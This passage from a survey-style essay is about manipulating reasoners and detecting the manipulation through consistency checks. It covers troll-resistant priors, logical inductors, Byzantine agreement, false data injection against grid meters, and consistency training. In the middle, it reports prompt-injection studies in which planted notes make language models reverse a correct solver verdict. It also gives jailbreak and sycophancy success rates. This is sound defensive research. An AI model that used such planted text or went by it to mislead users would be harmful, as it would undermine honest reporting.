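The troll can find a suitable t by listing theorems and calculating how the reasoner would respond to each. To do this, the troll must know the full prior and may need a lot of computing time.

For naturalistic updates, Demski applies the same method to the statement that x is not refutable. If x is refutable, it implies everything, so "x implies t" is already provable, and a new proof of it rules out none of the cases where x is refutable. Since x can't be true if it is refutable, lowering the probability that x is not refutable also limits the probability of x. The troll can lower the probability of x only if the reasoner thinks x might be refutable, and raise it only if the reasoner thinks x might be provable. Demski shows that for some sentences that can be neither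 proved nor refuted, the reasoner never rules out either possibility.

If x has a proof or a refutation, the swings end when the reasoner sees it. Before then, the troll may be able to make the reasoner almost certain of the wrong answer.

### A small example

Let x, p and q be three sentences, each independently true with probability ½. They can be true or false in eight equally likely combinations, and x is true in four of them.

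| Step | Combinations with x true | Combinations with x false | Probability of x |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 4 | 4 | 1/2 |
| Proof that p implies x | 4 | 2 | 2/3 |
| Proof that x implies q | 2 | 2 | 1/2 |

The proof that p implies x rules out the combinations where p is true and x is false. The proof that x implies q then rules out those where x is true and q is false. The troll can repeat the cycle with a fresh pair of sentences. It can also keep pushing in one direction: ten proofs in a row, each showing that a different fresh sentence implies x, raise the odds of x from 1:1 to 1,024:1.

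The reasoner never contradicts itself in this example, because each change in its probability for x follows from a new proof. The order of a finite set of proofs doesn't affect the final probability, since ten proofs in each direction always bring it back to ½. Order still matters because the troll controls which proofs have arrived when the reasoner has to act, and because the troll never runs out of proofs.

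The example leaves out the hard part of the theorem, which is showing that the troll always has suitable sentences. If p is refutable and q is provable, both implications are true whether or not x is. A reasoner that already knew the status of p and q would ignore the implications. The theorem shows that any computable reasoner of this kind leaves enough such sentences unrecognised for the troll to continue. Real sentences are also rarely independent, so the troll would have to recalculate their probabilities after every proof.

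The reasoner also treats each proof as one it came across by chance. If it knew that the troll always picks a refutable p, it would conclude that p is false, and x would stay at ½.

### A prior that resists trolling

Sam Eisenstat found a prior that avoids the problem, which *An Untrollable Mathematician* sets out. The reasoner imagines that nature announces true sentences one at a time, at random:

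1. Give every sentence S a positive weight μ(S), so that all the weights add up to 1.
2. Draw a sentence at random according to the weights. Keep it if propositional logic alone reveals no conflict with the sentences already kept. Otherwise, draw again.
3. Repeat this forever. The probability of S is the chance that it appears anywhere in the sequence.
4. When somebody proves a sentence, condition on that sentence being the next one in the sequence.

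Demski had already proposed a prior built from random sequences of sentences. Eisenstat treated the sequence as the order in which the reasoner learns things, so the reasoner conditions on a sentence being announced at a particular point, not only on its being true or provable.

As long as the announcements haven't settled S, S could be the next sentence drawn, so its probability is at least μ(S). The negation of S could also be drawn next, so the probability of S is at most 1 − μ(not S). If S and its negation each have a weight of 0.1, the reasoner's belief in S stays between 10% and 90% until the announcements settle S, however many implications the troll proves.

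These limits alone would still allow the cycle between ½ and ⅔, but it dies out because the troll eventually runs out of proofs that can move the probability of x by much. Suppose that x and its negation each have a weight of 0.01. Choose a finite set of sentences that includes both and is large enough that the sentences outside it have a combined weight of only 0.0001. A finite set has only finitely many logical relations among its members, so the troll eventually has none left to reveal. After that, a new proof can affect x only through a sentence outside the set. The chance of drawing such a sentence before x or its negation is about 0.0001/0.0201, or 0.5%, so no further proof can move the probability of x by more than about half a percentage point. A larger set gives a tighter limit.

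The reasoner's probabilities therefore converge whatever the order of the proofs, and their limits depend only on which sentences the reasoner is eventually shown. If it is eventually shown every theorem, the limits are fully coherent.

This protection is weak for all but finitely many sentences. Because the weights add up to 1, fewer than 100 sentences can weigh more than 0.01, and for every other sentence, the lower limit on its probability is 1% or less. For any fixed positive threshold, only finitely many sentences can weigh more. The reasoner's designer could give the most weight to sentences that matter, but mathematics has many infinite families of similar sentences, such as a claim about each whole number, and it would be arbitrary to protect the first few dozen and not the rest.

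The reasoner also never learns that it has an adversary. After a hundred proofs chosen to lower its belief in x, it still expects the next announcement to be drawn according to the same fixed weights. By contrast, a person who saw only blue blocks come out of a box of red and blue ones would suspect that someone was choosing them.

Appel (2018), in *Further Progress on a Bayesian Version of Logical Uncertainty*, tried to let the reasoner learn more from the announcements. Appel's reasoner also draws random programs that accept or reject lists of sentences, and discards any program that rejects the list so far. The surviving programs represent patterns that true sentences seem to follow. One of the problems Appel left open is that a useful rule can reach a point where it forbids both a sentence and its negation, so the reasoner comes to expect that the rule will eventually stop applying.

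### Evidence that somebody has selected

*Filtered evidence* defines the term as evidence that somebody selected because it supports or opposes a hypothesis. In *What Evidence Filtered Evidence?*, a clever arguer tries to sell a box that may contain a diamond. The arguer must say only true things but can leave things out, and points out that the box has a blue stamp, which is more common on boxes with diamonds. The buyer should consider both how often empty boxes have a blue stamp and how likely the arguer would be to mention the stamp if the box were empty.

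Accounting for how evidence was selected can change a listener's conclusion a lot. *Heads I Win, Tails?—Never Heard of Her* illustrates selective reporting with coin flips. Suppose a coin is equally likely to be fair or biased to land heads 80% of the time. A reporter flips it ten times and mentions only the six heads. A listener who counts only those six flips concludes there is a 94% chance that the coin is biased. A listener who knows that there were ten flips and that the reporter mentions only heads infers that the other four were tails, and puts the chance at 30%.

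Omissions can also make supporting evidence count against a claim. If a listener expects a speaker to give the strongest argument available, a weak argument suggests that the speaker has nothing stronger. *A pragmatic account of the weak evidence effect* (2021) predicts that the effect depends on this expectation, since a listener can take weak evidence at face value when the speaker isn't trying to persuade.

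A reasoner who allows for selection in this way can't expect its beliefs to move in a chosen direction on average. *Conservation of Expected Evidence* states the rule for a hypothesis H and possible evidence E:

P(H) = P(H | E) · P(E) + P(H | not E) · P(not E).

An ideal reasoner's current probability equals the average of the probabilities it might hold after looking, weighted by how likely each one is. *The Principle of Redundant Reflection* (2025) gives the example of an analyst who is about to run two trials with an unknown chance of success. Under the analyst's prior, that chance averages ½, and the probabilities of two successes, one and none are 30%, 40% and 30%. Those results would make the estimate ⅔, ½ and ⅓ respectively, and the weighted average of these estimates is still ½.

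An ideal reasoner may be able to predict which way its confidence will probably move. Suppose somebody is 90% sure of a general law and plans a test that would find a counterexample half the time if the law were false. The test has a 95% chance of finding nothing, which would raise their confidence to about 94.7%, and a 5% chance of finding a counterexample, which would lower it to zero. Weighted by their probabilities, these changes cancel exactly, so the expected confidence after the test is still 90%.

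If a reasoner knows that a troll is about to show it a proof that favours x, seeing the proof should hardly change its belief in x unless the proof is stronger or weaker than it expected. Reasoning this way would defeat the troll, but it requires an accurate model of how the troll chooses proofs.

In *Thinking About Filtered Evidence Is (Very!) Hard*, Demski argues that this causes mathematical trouble for the Bayesian approach. To work out why a speaker said something, a reasoner may need to know everything the speaker will say later. Suppose it considers the hypothesis that a speaker is honest and will eventually recite every theorem of arithmetic. Under this hypothesis, every provable sentence is true and every refutable one is false. A reasoner that worked out all these consequences could separate provable from refutable sentences by computing their probabilities under the hypothesis.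 No program can do that, so a computable reasoner must either leave the hypothesis out or miss some of its consequences.

This limits what a reasoner can do in the worst case. A reasoner can easily model a reporter who leaves out tails. Selection is harder to correct when many honest people leave out the same things for the same reasons, because comparing their reports doesn't reveal what is missing.

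### Beliefs that no efficient trader can exploit

Garrabrant and his co-authors instead required only that nobody could go on making money from the reasoner's mistakes. The reasoner did not need to keep its beliefs coherent at every moment or update them by Bayes' rule.

The usual standard, which rules out every Dutch book, is too strict for a reasoner with limited computing power, because a bookmaker who knows one logical fact that the reasoner doesn't can guarantee a profit. Garrabrant and colleagues weaken it as follows. On each day n, the reasoner publishes a probability for every sentence, which is also the price in dollars of a share that is worth a dollar if the sentence is true and nothing if it is false. A separate process proves more theorems over time. A trader sees the prices so far and decides what to buy and sell, using a strategy computable in time polynomial in n.

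A world is an assignment of true or false to every sentence, and it is plausible on day n if it obeys propositional logic and agrees with everything proved by then. Let Tᵢ be the trader's trades on day i, including the cash paid or received, and let W(·) be their value in world W. A trader exploits the market if the values

W(T₁ + T₂ + … + Tₙ),

taken over all days n and all worlds W plausible on day n, never fall below some fixed amount but have no upper limit. In other words, the trader can make unlimited profits while risking only a limited loss. A reasoner that no efficient trader can exploit is called a logical inductor.

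Suppose a reasoner prices "1 + 1 = 2" at 50 cents every day, a trader buys one share a day, and the proof arrives on day 10. Before then, the trader has spent at most $4.50 on shares that might be worthless. From day 10, every share is worth a dollar in all plausible worlds. The trader then gains another 50 cents a day forever, so the reasoner is not a logical inductor.

Some sentences seem to make safe prices impossible, such as one that is true exactly when its own price is below 50 cents. Traders should buy it below 50 cents and sell it at 50 cents or more. Garrabrant and his co-authors therefore require that a trader's orders change continuously with prices, so a trader who buys at one price and sells at another must do neither at some price in between. Each day, their algorithm combines a growing number of possible traders into a single one and looks for prices at which that trader has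 nothing to gain. They prove that this produces a logical inductor for any computable order of proofs.

A logical inductor can't swing forever like the reasoner in the small example. If it did, a trader could keep profiting by buying a share in x at 50 cents and selling it at 67 cents in every cycle. The price of each sentence must therefore settle. The final prices are also fully coherent, because a trader could keep profiting from any lasting contradiction among them.

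This is consistent with the trolling theorem, because a logical inductor doesn't form its new beliefs by conditioning a fixed prior on each proof. Demski had wanted Bayesian updates so that a reasoner would endorse its future beliefs. He later concluded that they were unnecessary, since a reasoner can trust its future judgement even if it can't predict how it will respond to a proof.

An adversary also has limited power to manipulate a logical inductor by withholding proofs. Suppose a slow program always outputs 0, 1 or 2, but nobody can prove this in general. The only way to prove it for a particular input is to run the program, which takes longer and longer for later inputs. The nth claim, that the program outputs 0, 1 or 2 on input n, is still easy to write down. Once n is large enough, a logical inductor gives this claim a probability close to 1 by day n, long before the proof appears.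 Otherwise, a trader could profit by buying the claims at low prices.

These guarantees apply only in the long run. On any given day, the prices of two incompatible sentences may add up to more than a dollar, and the reasoner may publish absurd prices for any finite number of days and still be a logical inductor. A trader may win a large sum, as long as its winnings don't grow without limit. The guarantees don't cover traders who need more than polynomial time to find a winning strategy. Garrabrant and his co-authors acknowledge that their algorithm is impractical, uses resources inefficiently, and has poor bounds on how quickly its beliefs improve.

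An adversary who needs only one wrong belief at the right moment may therefore still succeed. If a reasoner must decide on day 12 whether to act on x, the adversary can try to choose the proofs it sees over the first twelve days so that the price of x is misleading on that day. The price will eventually converge, but that doesn't help the reasoner on day 12.

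## When components check one another, does disagreement reveal the attack?

A system with several components can compare their outputs. If an attacker controls only some components, their outputs may contradict those of the others. A contradiction shows that something is wrong, but often not which component is at fault, and a careful attacker may leave no contradiction.

### The Byzantine generals

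A faulty component may give different information to different parts of a system. Engineers generally assumed that three processors could tolerate one such fault until Pease, Shostak and Lamport, in *Reaching Agreement in the Presence of Faults*, proved otherwise. Lamport, Shostak and Pease (1982), in *The Byzantine Generals Problem*, retold the problem as a story about an army. A commander sends an order to his lieutenants, and any of these generals, including the commander, may be a traitor. The loyal lieutenants need a procedure that meets two conditions:

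1. All loyal lieutenants obey the same order.
2. If the commander is loyal, they obey the order he sent.

Suppose a commander orders the first of two lieutenants to attack, but the second lieutenant tells him that the order was to retreat. If the second lieutenant is lying, the commander is loyal and the first lieutenant must attack. But the commander may be the traitor and have sent the two lieutenants different orders. The first lieutenant hears the same messages in both cases, so he must attack in both. By the same reasoning, a loyal second lieutenant who was ordered to retreat must retreat. A traitorous commander can therefore make two loyal lieutenants do different things, even though both know that somebody lied, because neither can tell who.

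An army needs at least 3m + 1 generals to cope with m traitors, so six generals can't cope with two. If they could, three generals could cope with one traitor by each playing two of the six, but three generals can't cope with one traitor. Lamport and his co-authors show that the bound still holds if the lieutenants only have to attack within ten minutes of one another.

Four generals, a commander and three lieutenants, can cope with one traitor. Each lieutenant tells the other two what order he received, then follows the majority of the three orders he knows about, or retreats if there is no majority. If one lieutenant is the traitor, each loyal lieutenant still has two correct orders out of three. If the commander is the traitor, all the lieutenants are loyal, so they have the same three orders and make the same choice. With more traitors, the generals also have to exchange reports about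 one another's reports. Four generals send nine messages in total, while seven generals coping with two traitors send 156.

Signatures that nobody can forge make the problem much easier. If the commander signs one order to attack and another to retreat, the lieutenants can compare the two and know that he is the traitor, because only he could have signed both. Three generals can then cope with one traitor, and a longer version of the procedure works for any number.

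In a computer, the commander might be a sensor and the lieutenants several processors that vote on what to do. Even if they are all connected to the same wire, one processor may read a weak signal as 0 and another as 1. The generals' procedure ensures that all the working processors use the same value, but not that the value is correct. A sensor that gives every processor the same false reading causes no disagreement, much as several runs of a language model tended to accept the same rumour after reading the same misleading posts.

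### A correct verdict, wrongly reported

An attacker can also interfere after a system has checked its answer. In some systems, a language model translates the user's logic question into a formula, a symbolic solver determines whether the formula's conditions can all be true, and a model reports the verdict to the user. Huang and Deng (2026), in *Analyzing the Narration Gap in LLM-Solver Loops*, studied the last step. They gave five small open models correct verdicts along with contradictory text, planted either inside the formula or in a note beside it.

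For example, a formula might require x or y to be true but also require both to be false. The solver correctly finds that this is impossible. If a planted note says that the verdict came from an outdated version of the formula, the model may tell the user that all the conditions can be met. Planted text made the models report the opposite of the verdict in 295 of 480 trials (61%). Without it, they almost always reported the verdict correctly. A note that contained no command was among the most effective attacks, succeeding 71% of the time.

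In 57% of the successful attacks, the model restated the solver's verdict correctly but then gave the opposite conclusion. In the others, it got both wrong. This matters for detection, because two simple checks each miss one kind of failure:

- Comparing the restated verdict with the solver's verdict misses the answers that restate it correctly and then contradict it.
- Comparing the restated verdict with the model's conclusion misses the answers that get both wrong, because those answers are consistent.

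Using both checks would detect every reversal, as would comparing the conclusion directly with the solver's verdict. The comparison has to include the solver's own output, because an attacker who influences the whole answer can make its parts agree with one another.

Warning the models that the formula and notes were untrusted reduced the attack success rate from 61% to 14%, but one attack written to counter this warning succeeded 43% of the time. Huang and Deng recommend having ordinary software convert the verdict into the answer, so that the model can't change the conclusion. This works when the answer follows directly from the verdict and the formula represents the user's question correctly.

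Attack success rates against undefended models ranged from 28% for Qwen-2.5-14B to 91% for gpt-oss-20B. The five models had between 8 and 20 billion parameters, so these rates may not apply to larger ones. In a separate test, gpt-oss-20B never contradicted a correct verdict under pressure from a user, so a model that resists such pressure can still be vulnerable to planted text.

A model that explains another program's decisions can also fail to reveal an attack. Raval, Shenoy and Vaidheeswaran (2026), in *Triggers and Diagnostics for LLM-Based Interpretability Failures in Active Inference Agents*, had language models explain the decisions of a program that tracks electricity demand in Germany. When the researchers falsified the demand readings, the program's estimate drifted away from the true value, but the models mentioned nothing unusual in any of their 30 explanations. The explanations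 were consistent with the program's false estimate, so comparing the two would not have revealed the attack. The models had no independent source of demand figures and were instructed to explain the program's actions, not to check its data.

The result doesn't show that such explanations miss every kind of drift. Raval and colleagues tested only one size of false reading, which moved the estimate by little more than the program's usual error. They also didn't test whether a simple statistical detector would have noticed the change.

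### Testing meter readings against one another

Operators of power grids have long used disagreement to find faulty meters. Software estimates the state of the grid from many meter readings, and because there are more readings than unknown quantities, the readings can be checked against one another. Liu, Ning and Reiter (2009), in *False Data Injection Attacks against State Estimation in Electric Power Grids*, describe the standard test. Let x be the n unknown quantities, z the m readings and e the meters' errors. A matrix H gives the reading that each meter should show for any state of the grid, so that

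z = Hx + e.

The software estimates the state by weighted least squares, giving more weight to more accurate meters:

x̂ = (HᵀWH)⁻¹HᵀWz,

where W holds the weights. The residual, z − Hx̂, is the difference between the actual readings and the ones that the estimate implies. If its length exceeds a threshold, the software reports a bad measurement. Operators set the threshold by deciding how often they will tolerate a false alarm.

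Suppose three equally accurate meters measure x₁, x₂ and x₁ + x₂, and correctly read 10, 20 and 30. An attacker raises the first reading to 11, so no values of x₁ and x₂ fit all three readings. The best fit is about 10.67 and 19.67, which misses each reading by about 0.33. The length of the residual is the square root of the sum of the three squared misses, or about 0.58. If the meters' normal errors have a standard deviation of 0.2, a threshold of 0.39 gives a false alarm about 5% of the time. The residual of 0.58 is above that threshold, so it sets off the alarm.

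The residual doesn't show which meter is wrong, because raising the second reading by 1 or lowering the third by 1 would have left the same residual. With more meters, the software can often find the faulty one by removing the reading with the largest residual, adjusted for each meter's normal error, and repeating the test. But several related errors can make a correct reading look like the worst one.

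### False readings that fit together

If the attacker raises the first and third readings by 1 each, the meters show 11, 20 and 31. The estimate x₁ = 11 and x₂ = 20 fits all three exactly, so the residual is zero even though the estimate of x₁ is wrong.

Liu and colleagues showed that the same attack works on any system of this form. The attacker chooses an error c to introduce into the estimate and adds Hc to the readings. The new estimate is x̂ + c, and the new residual is

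(z + Hc) − H(x̂ + c) = z − Hx̂,

which is the same as before. If the original readings passed the test, the false ones pass too, however large c is. Liu and his co-authors call this a false data injection attack.

The attacker must control enough meters to make every affected reading agree. With m meters and n unknowns, any m − n + 1 meters are always enough, so any two of the three would do in the example. In a standard test grid with 300 nodes, 1,122 meters and 299 unknowns, that number is 824. But an attacker who could choose which meters to alter needed only four, both in this grid and in four smaller ones. Four were enough because the estimated state of a node connected by a single line affects only four readings: the power entering or leaving the grid at each end of the line, and the flow measured at each end.

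An attacker who can't choose the meters has a harder task. An attacker controlling a random 30% of the meters could mount an attack about 60% of the time in the 300-node grid, but only about 10% of the time in a 118-node grid. An attacker who didn't mind changing other unknowns too needed no more than 27 meters to introduce a specific error into any one unknown in the 300-node grid.

These results come from simulations that used a simplified, linear model of power flow. The attacker also has to know H, which power companies usually keep secret, and must alter the readings before the estimation software uses them. The researchers acknowledge that both are difficult but warn against assuming they are impossible.

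The equations also show which meters a defender should protect. A hidden attack must leave every protected reading unchanged, so the entry of Hc for each protected meter must be zero. If the protected meters are enough to determine all the unknowns, this is true only when c = 0, so no hidden attack is possible. In the three-meter example, protecting the first two meters is enough. Protecting only the third isn't, because the attacker can raise the first reading by 1 and lower the second by 1. Adding more meters would not help if the attacker controlled them too.

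An attacker who can satisfy every check leaves no contradiction to detect. A check's value therefore depends on which of its inputs the attacker cannot change, and even many checks may offer little protection if the attacker can change the inputs to all of them.

### Overlapping parts of an image

A system can also compare its own outputs for different parts of one input. *Characterizing Adversarial Examples Based on Spatial Consistency Information for Semantic Segmentation* (Xiao, Deng and colleagues, 2018) uses this idea to detect adversarial images in semantic segmentation, where a model labels every pixel of a picture as, for example, road, car or pedestrian. An attacker can alter a street scene slightly so that the model labels it as a scene without cars, or produces labels in the shape of Hello Kitty.

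The model labels each pixel using the pixels around it. The detector therefore chooses two overlapping square patches at random, has the model label each patch separately, and compares the labels where the patches overlap. For each class, it divides the number of pixels that get this label in both patches by the number that get it in at least one. If the model labels 80 pixels "car" in both patches and 100 in at least one, the score for cars is 0.8. The detector averages the scores over the classes and repeats the comparison for up to 50 pairs of patches. It raises an alarm if the average is below the lowest score from a set of ordinary images.

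On ordinary images, the labels differed mainly at the edges of objects. They differed much more on adversarial images, because cutting out a patch removes part of the context that the attack relied on. The detector's AUC, the probability that it rates a random adversarial image as more suspicious than a random ordinary one, was close to 100%, whereas guessing would give 50%. Xiao and colleagues report that the detector also worked when attackers had full access to the model and knew the detection method.

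That result covers only the study's attacks, which used two methods. Earlier researchers had already defeated several defences and detectors for image classifiers, sometimes without knowing how those defences and detectors worked. Xiao and his co-authors also tested a detector that compared an image's labels before and after blurring, and it failed against attackers who knew about it.

The patches all come from the image that the attacker altered, so unlike protected meters, they are not independent of the attacker. The defence relies on it being hard to find one alteration that produces matching false labels in every patch the detector might choose. Choosing the patches at random makes such an alteration harder to find, but doesn't guarantee that none exists.

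### Measuring how far data are from fitting together

Many systems combine sources that measure different things, such as a compass bearing and the strength of a radio signal. To compare these measurements, engineers need a model of how they relate. *Sheaves are the canonical datastructure for sensor integration* (2016) represents these relationships with a sheaf, a mathematical structure that specifies which values each source can give and how to compare them. It calculates a consistency radius, a number that measures how much the data disagree and is zero when they agree perfectly.

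Software that combines conflicting readings into one consistent picture has to alter some of them, and the radius also sets a lower limit on how much. The guaranteed profit someone could make by betting against a language model's forecasts measures their incoherence in a similar way.

Dietz and Robinson (2026), in *Statistical Sheaf Modeling Methods for Measuring Qualia Structures*, introduce the idea by fitting a straight line to four points. Each point should have the height that the line predicts, and the best line makes the overall mismatch smallest. They apply the same method to vision. Each eye's image implies what the other eye should see where their views overlap. A statistical test can estimate how likely a mismatch of the observed size would be if both eyes were looking at the same scene.

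*A Sheaf Theoretical Approach to Uncertainty Quantification of Heterogeneous Geolocation Information* (2019) calculates the radius for sensors used to track a bear. At one moment, the radius was 464.5 metres because a receiver and the GPS unit on the bear disagreed by that much, while the other sensors agreed more closely. The calculation shows where the largest disagreement was, but not whether the receiver or the GPS was wrong.

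A small radius also doesn't rule out an attack. In the three-meter example, the false readings 11, 20 and 31 have a radius of zero.

### Finding the claims that conflict

Claims in ordinary language have no matrix that says how they should fit together, so a system needs another way to judge whether they conflict. He and colleagues use a language model as the judge in QXR, their method for repairing a set of claims. It looks for a minimal conflict, a set of claims that is inconsistent only as a whole. In their experiments, it worked as follows:

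1. The judge decides whether the whole set is consistent. If it is, the procedure ends.
2. If it isn't, QXR splits the set in two and has the judge assess the halves. If one half is inconsistent by itself, the search continues there.
3. If both halves are consistent, the conflict must involve claims from each. QXR keeps one half in place while it narrows down the other, then narrows down the first.
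4. Once it has found a minimal conflict, QXR removes one of its claims and starts again with the rest.

The number of judgements needed to find a conflict among k of N claims grows roughly in proportion to k log N. Comparing every pair among 30 claims takes 435 judgements and would still miss some conflicts, such as three reports that agree in pairs but can't all be true.

The number of claims lost depends on which ones QXR removes. Suppose a system has collected four claims about who arrived first at a meeting:

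- A: Dana arrived before Eli.
- B: Eli arrived before Farah.
- C: Farah arrived before Dana.
- D: Dana arrived last.

There are two minimal conflicts. A, B and C form a circle, and A contradicts D. Removing A resolves both and keeps the other three claims. But a method that first finds only the conflict between A and D might remove D, and then have to remove a second claim when it finds the circle.

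To guarantee the smallest repair, a method must account for all the conflicts, and their number can grow exponentially with the number of claims. Even with a complete list, finding the smallest set of claims that includes at least one from each conflict is NP-hard. A common shortcut is to repeatedly remove the claim that appears in the most known conflicts, which gives a reasonable repair but not always the smallest.

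He and his co-authors compared QXR with asking a model to return the largest consistent subset. VitaminC and FEVER are collections of claims for testing fact-checkers, and RAMDocs contains conflicting search results. In the table, precision is the share of kept claims that belong in a correct repair, and recall is the share of claims in a correct repair that the method kept.

| Test | Judge | Direct request: precision | Direct request: recall | QXR: precision | QXR: recall |
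|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| VitaminC | Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 99.7% | 61.7% | 97.5% | 95.7% |
| VitaminC | Claude Opus 4.6 | 65.4% | 57.4% | 98.5% | 96.8% |
| FEVER | Claude Opus 4.6 | 99.5% | 98.4% | 97.1% | 95.8% |
| FEVER | GPT-OSS-120B | 97.6% | 97.5% | 99.2% | 98.0% |
| RAMDocs | Qwen2.5 32B | 85.2% | 83.9% | 85.4% | 99.8% |
| RAMDocs | Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 96.2% | 81.4% | 88.7% | 85.4% |

Models that received a direct request usually removed too many claims. More elaborate prompts, including some that sampled several answers, still tended to remove too many. QXR kept more of the valid claims and had the better combined score in 17 of the 19 pairings of model and dataset, while the direct request did better with Opus 4.6 on FEVER and Sonnet 4.5 on RAMDocs. QXR uses many more model calls.

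The scores don't show that QXR keeps the true claims. In VitaminC, every planted contradiction is between two claims, and removing either one counts as correct if both removals give an equally small repair. A method that always kept the false claim could therefore score perfectly. These pairs also don't test whether QXR can find conflicts that appear only among three or more claims.

The contradictions came from existing datasets, not from an attacker trying to defeat QXR. If an attacker planted C and D, the smallest repair would remove the true claim, A. An attacker could also add text to a claim to influence the judge, which has to read the claims to compare them.

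He and his co-authors suggest an extension that sets a higher penalty for removing some claims than others. If A and B came from trusted sources and had a penalty of three points each, while C and D had a penalty of one point each, removing C and D would total two points and removing A would total three. The repair with the lowest total penalty would then keep both trusted claims. They haven't tested this version, and it would resist an attacker only if the attacker couldn't influence which sources the system trusts.

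## Does making a system more consistent make it harder to manipulate?

A spam filter that blocks one wording of a message and passes another can become consistent by blocking both or by passing both, but only blocking both hurts the spammer. Consistency would stop a trader from making a guaranteed profit off a system's contradictions, but an adversary who wants a particular answer may still get it from a consistent system. Developers also can't train a system on every consistency rule, so the benefit depends largely on whether gains on the few rules they choose carry over to other rules and to unfamiliar attacks.

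### Prompting for consistency

Fluri and colleagues tried the easiest method, which is to ask the model to be consistent. They told GPT-4 to write down the opposite of each forecasting question and answer both together. If the model is asked about an event in one session and its opposite in another, it should then reason about the same pair of questions both times. They also tried telling the model to restate each question in a standard form and answer that version. The table shows the share of strong violations under each instruction.

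| Model | Instruction | Negation | Paraphrase | Bayes' rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | none | 10.9% | 12.5% | 58.8% |
| GPT-4 | write the opposite | 2.9% | 17.3% | 68.6% |
| GPT-4 | restate the question | 12.6% | 14.4% | 62.7% |
| GPT-3.5-turbo | none | 52.6% | 30.8% | 68.6% |
| GPT-3.5-turbo | write the opposite | 37.1% | 41.3% | 51.0% |
| GPT-3.5-turbo | restate the question | 44.0% | 37.5% | 45.1% |

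Writing the opposite cut GPT-4's negation violations from 19 to 5 out of 175 pairs. GPT-4's violations of the other two rules rose by only five cases each, and Fluri and colleagues don't consider the change for Bayes' rule significant. Restating the question didn't reduce paraphrase violations in either model, partly because the models restated the same question in different ways. It did reduce GPT-3.5-turbo's violations of Bayes' rule, which it wasn't designed to do. These results don't suggest that improving one kind of consistency reliably improves another.

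### Repairing forecasts by arbitrage

Paleka and colleagues built ArbitrageForecaster, which adjusts an ordinary forecaster's probabilities to make them more consistent. Given a question, it generates a related one, such as the negation, and gets the ordinary forecaster's probability for each. It treats these probabilities as market prices, calculates the consistent prices that would remain after a trader exploited any inconsistency, and returns the new price for the original question. If the forecaster gives 60% to both an event and its complement, ArbitrageForecaster returns 50%.

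This repair doesn't guarantee consistency even on the rule it uses. Suppose a forecaster gives 50% to a question, 60% to a paraphrase of it, and 70% to a paraphrase of the paraphrase. Repairing the first forecast with the second gives about 55%, but repairing the second with the third gives about 65%, so the repaired forecasts still differ by about 10 points. Paleka and colleagues therefore repeated the process up to four times. The table shows how often GPT-4o-mini, after four rounds, failed tests based on news questions.

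| Rule used for repair | Negation | Paraphrase | "A and B" | Conditional probability | Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| none | 43% | 27% | 20% | 88% | 0.185 |
| negation | 9% | 17% | 65% | 96% | 0.201 |
| paraphrase | 44% | 3% | 12% | 95% | 0.175 |
| negation and paraphrase | 6% | 2% | 39% | 98% | 0.202 |
| expected evidence | 53% | 18% | 5% | 87% | 0.173 |

Repairing negation more than tripled the failures on "A and B", the rule that two events can't be more likely to happen together than either is alone. To see how this can happen, suppose a forecaster gives A 30% and "A and B" 20%, which is consistent. It correctly gives "not A" 70%, but it gives "not both" only 50%, which implies 50% for "A and B". The repair leaves A at 30% and raises "A and B" to 33%, halfway between odds of 1 to 4 and 1 to 1 on a logarithmic scale, so "A and B" is now rated more likely than A.

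Accuracy improved slightly in two versions and worsened slightly in the other two, so Paleka and colleagues report no reliable gain. The last version, however, reduced the average size of violations on all ten rules tested, although the share of negation tests that failed rose. It repairs violations of the conservation of expected evidence, the rule that a forecast must equal the weighted average of its possible later values. The improvement may come from averaging more forecasts per question, which tends to cancel random errors whatever rule is used. Comparing this version with a plain average of repeated forecasts would show how much the rule itself contributed.

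Repair is also expensive. Using all ten rules once takes 49 model calls per question, and each of those calls requires another 49 in the next round. Paleka and colleagues estimate a cost of about 2 cents for one round and $2,500 for four.

### Training a model to ignore the manipulation

Consistency training teaches a model to respond to a manipulated prompt the same way it responds to the clean version. For example, "What is 2 + 2?" is a clean prompt, and adding "I like answer A, but what do you think?" makes it a manipulated one. The method treats jailbreaks the same way as sycophancy, a model's tendency to agree with whatever the user believes.

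Chua and co-authors introduced the method in 2024 to reduce biased reasoning. Their version, bias-augmented consistency training, works on outputs. The untrained model answers the clean prompt x, and training then raises the probability of that same answer, y₀, when the model reads the manipulated prompt x′. Irpan, Turner and colleagues (2025), in *Consistency Training Helps Stop Sycophancy and Jailbreaks*, compared this with training on activations, the numbers that a network computes internally as it reads. The two methods minimise, respectively,

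−log p(y₀ | x′) and the average of ‖h(x′) − h₀(x)‖²,

where h stands for the activations of the model in training and h₀ for those of the untrained model. The average covers every layer of the network, but only the part of the text that follows the manipulation and is the same in both prompts.

To check that activations matter, Irpan and colleagues first copied them from the clean prompt into Gemma 2 2B, a small Google model, as it read the manipulated one. The model then avoided the user's wrong answer 86% of the time, compared with 49% without the copying. Training the model to keep its activations consistent across the two prompts raised the rate to only 64%, and training it to keep its outputs consistent raised it to 62%. On Gemini 2.5 Flash, a much larger model, the rate was already 86.0% and rose to 86.7% with activation training and 89.2% with output training.

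The two methods differed far more on jailbreaks. The next table also includes a model trained in a more conventional way, on refusals written by an older model.

| Model | Trained on | ClearHarm: attack success | WildguardTest: attack success | XSTest: harmless requests answered | WildJailbreak: harmless requests answered |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | no extra training | 67.8% | 47.2% | 89.5% | 98.1% |
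| Gemini 2.5 Flash | activations | 52.2% | 24.0% | 81.4% | 95.2% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | outputs | 2.9% | 8.4% | 77.9% | 73.1% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | older model's refusals | 11.2% | 13.9% | 82.6% | 87.5% |
| Gemma 3 27B | no extra training | 76.4% | 55.5% | 93.0% | 97.1% |
| Gemma 3 27B | activations | 56.3% | 38.7% | 94.2% | 100.0% |
| Gemma 3 27B | outputs | 11.0% | 18.4% | 93.0% | 89.4% |
| Gemma 3 27B | older model's refusals | 6.1% | 17.4% | 83.3% | 69.9% |

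Output training nearly stopped the ClearHarm attacks on Gemini, but Gemini then refused about a quarter of the harmless WildJailbreak requests. Those requests were chosen because they look harmful, so ordinary users would see fewer refusals. Irpan and colleagues expect that adding examples of such requests with proper answers would fix this, though they didn't try it. Activation training reduced helpfulness less but let many more attacks through. Training on the older model's refusals did about as well overall as output training, so the large drop in successful attacks doesn't show that consistency is a better target than refusal. Consistency training is more practical when a developer changes the rules, because the model produces the new examples itself.

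### New attacks and correct suggestions

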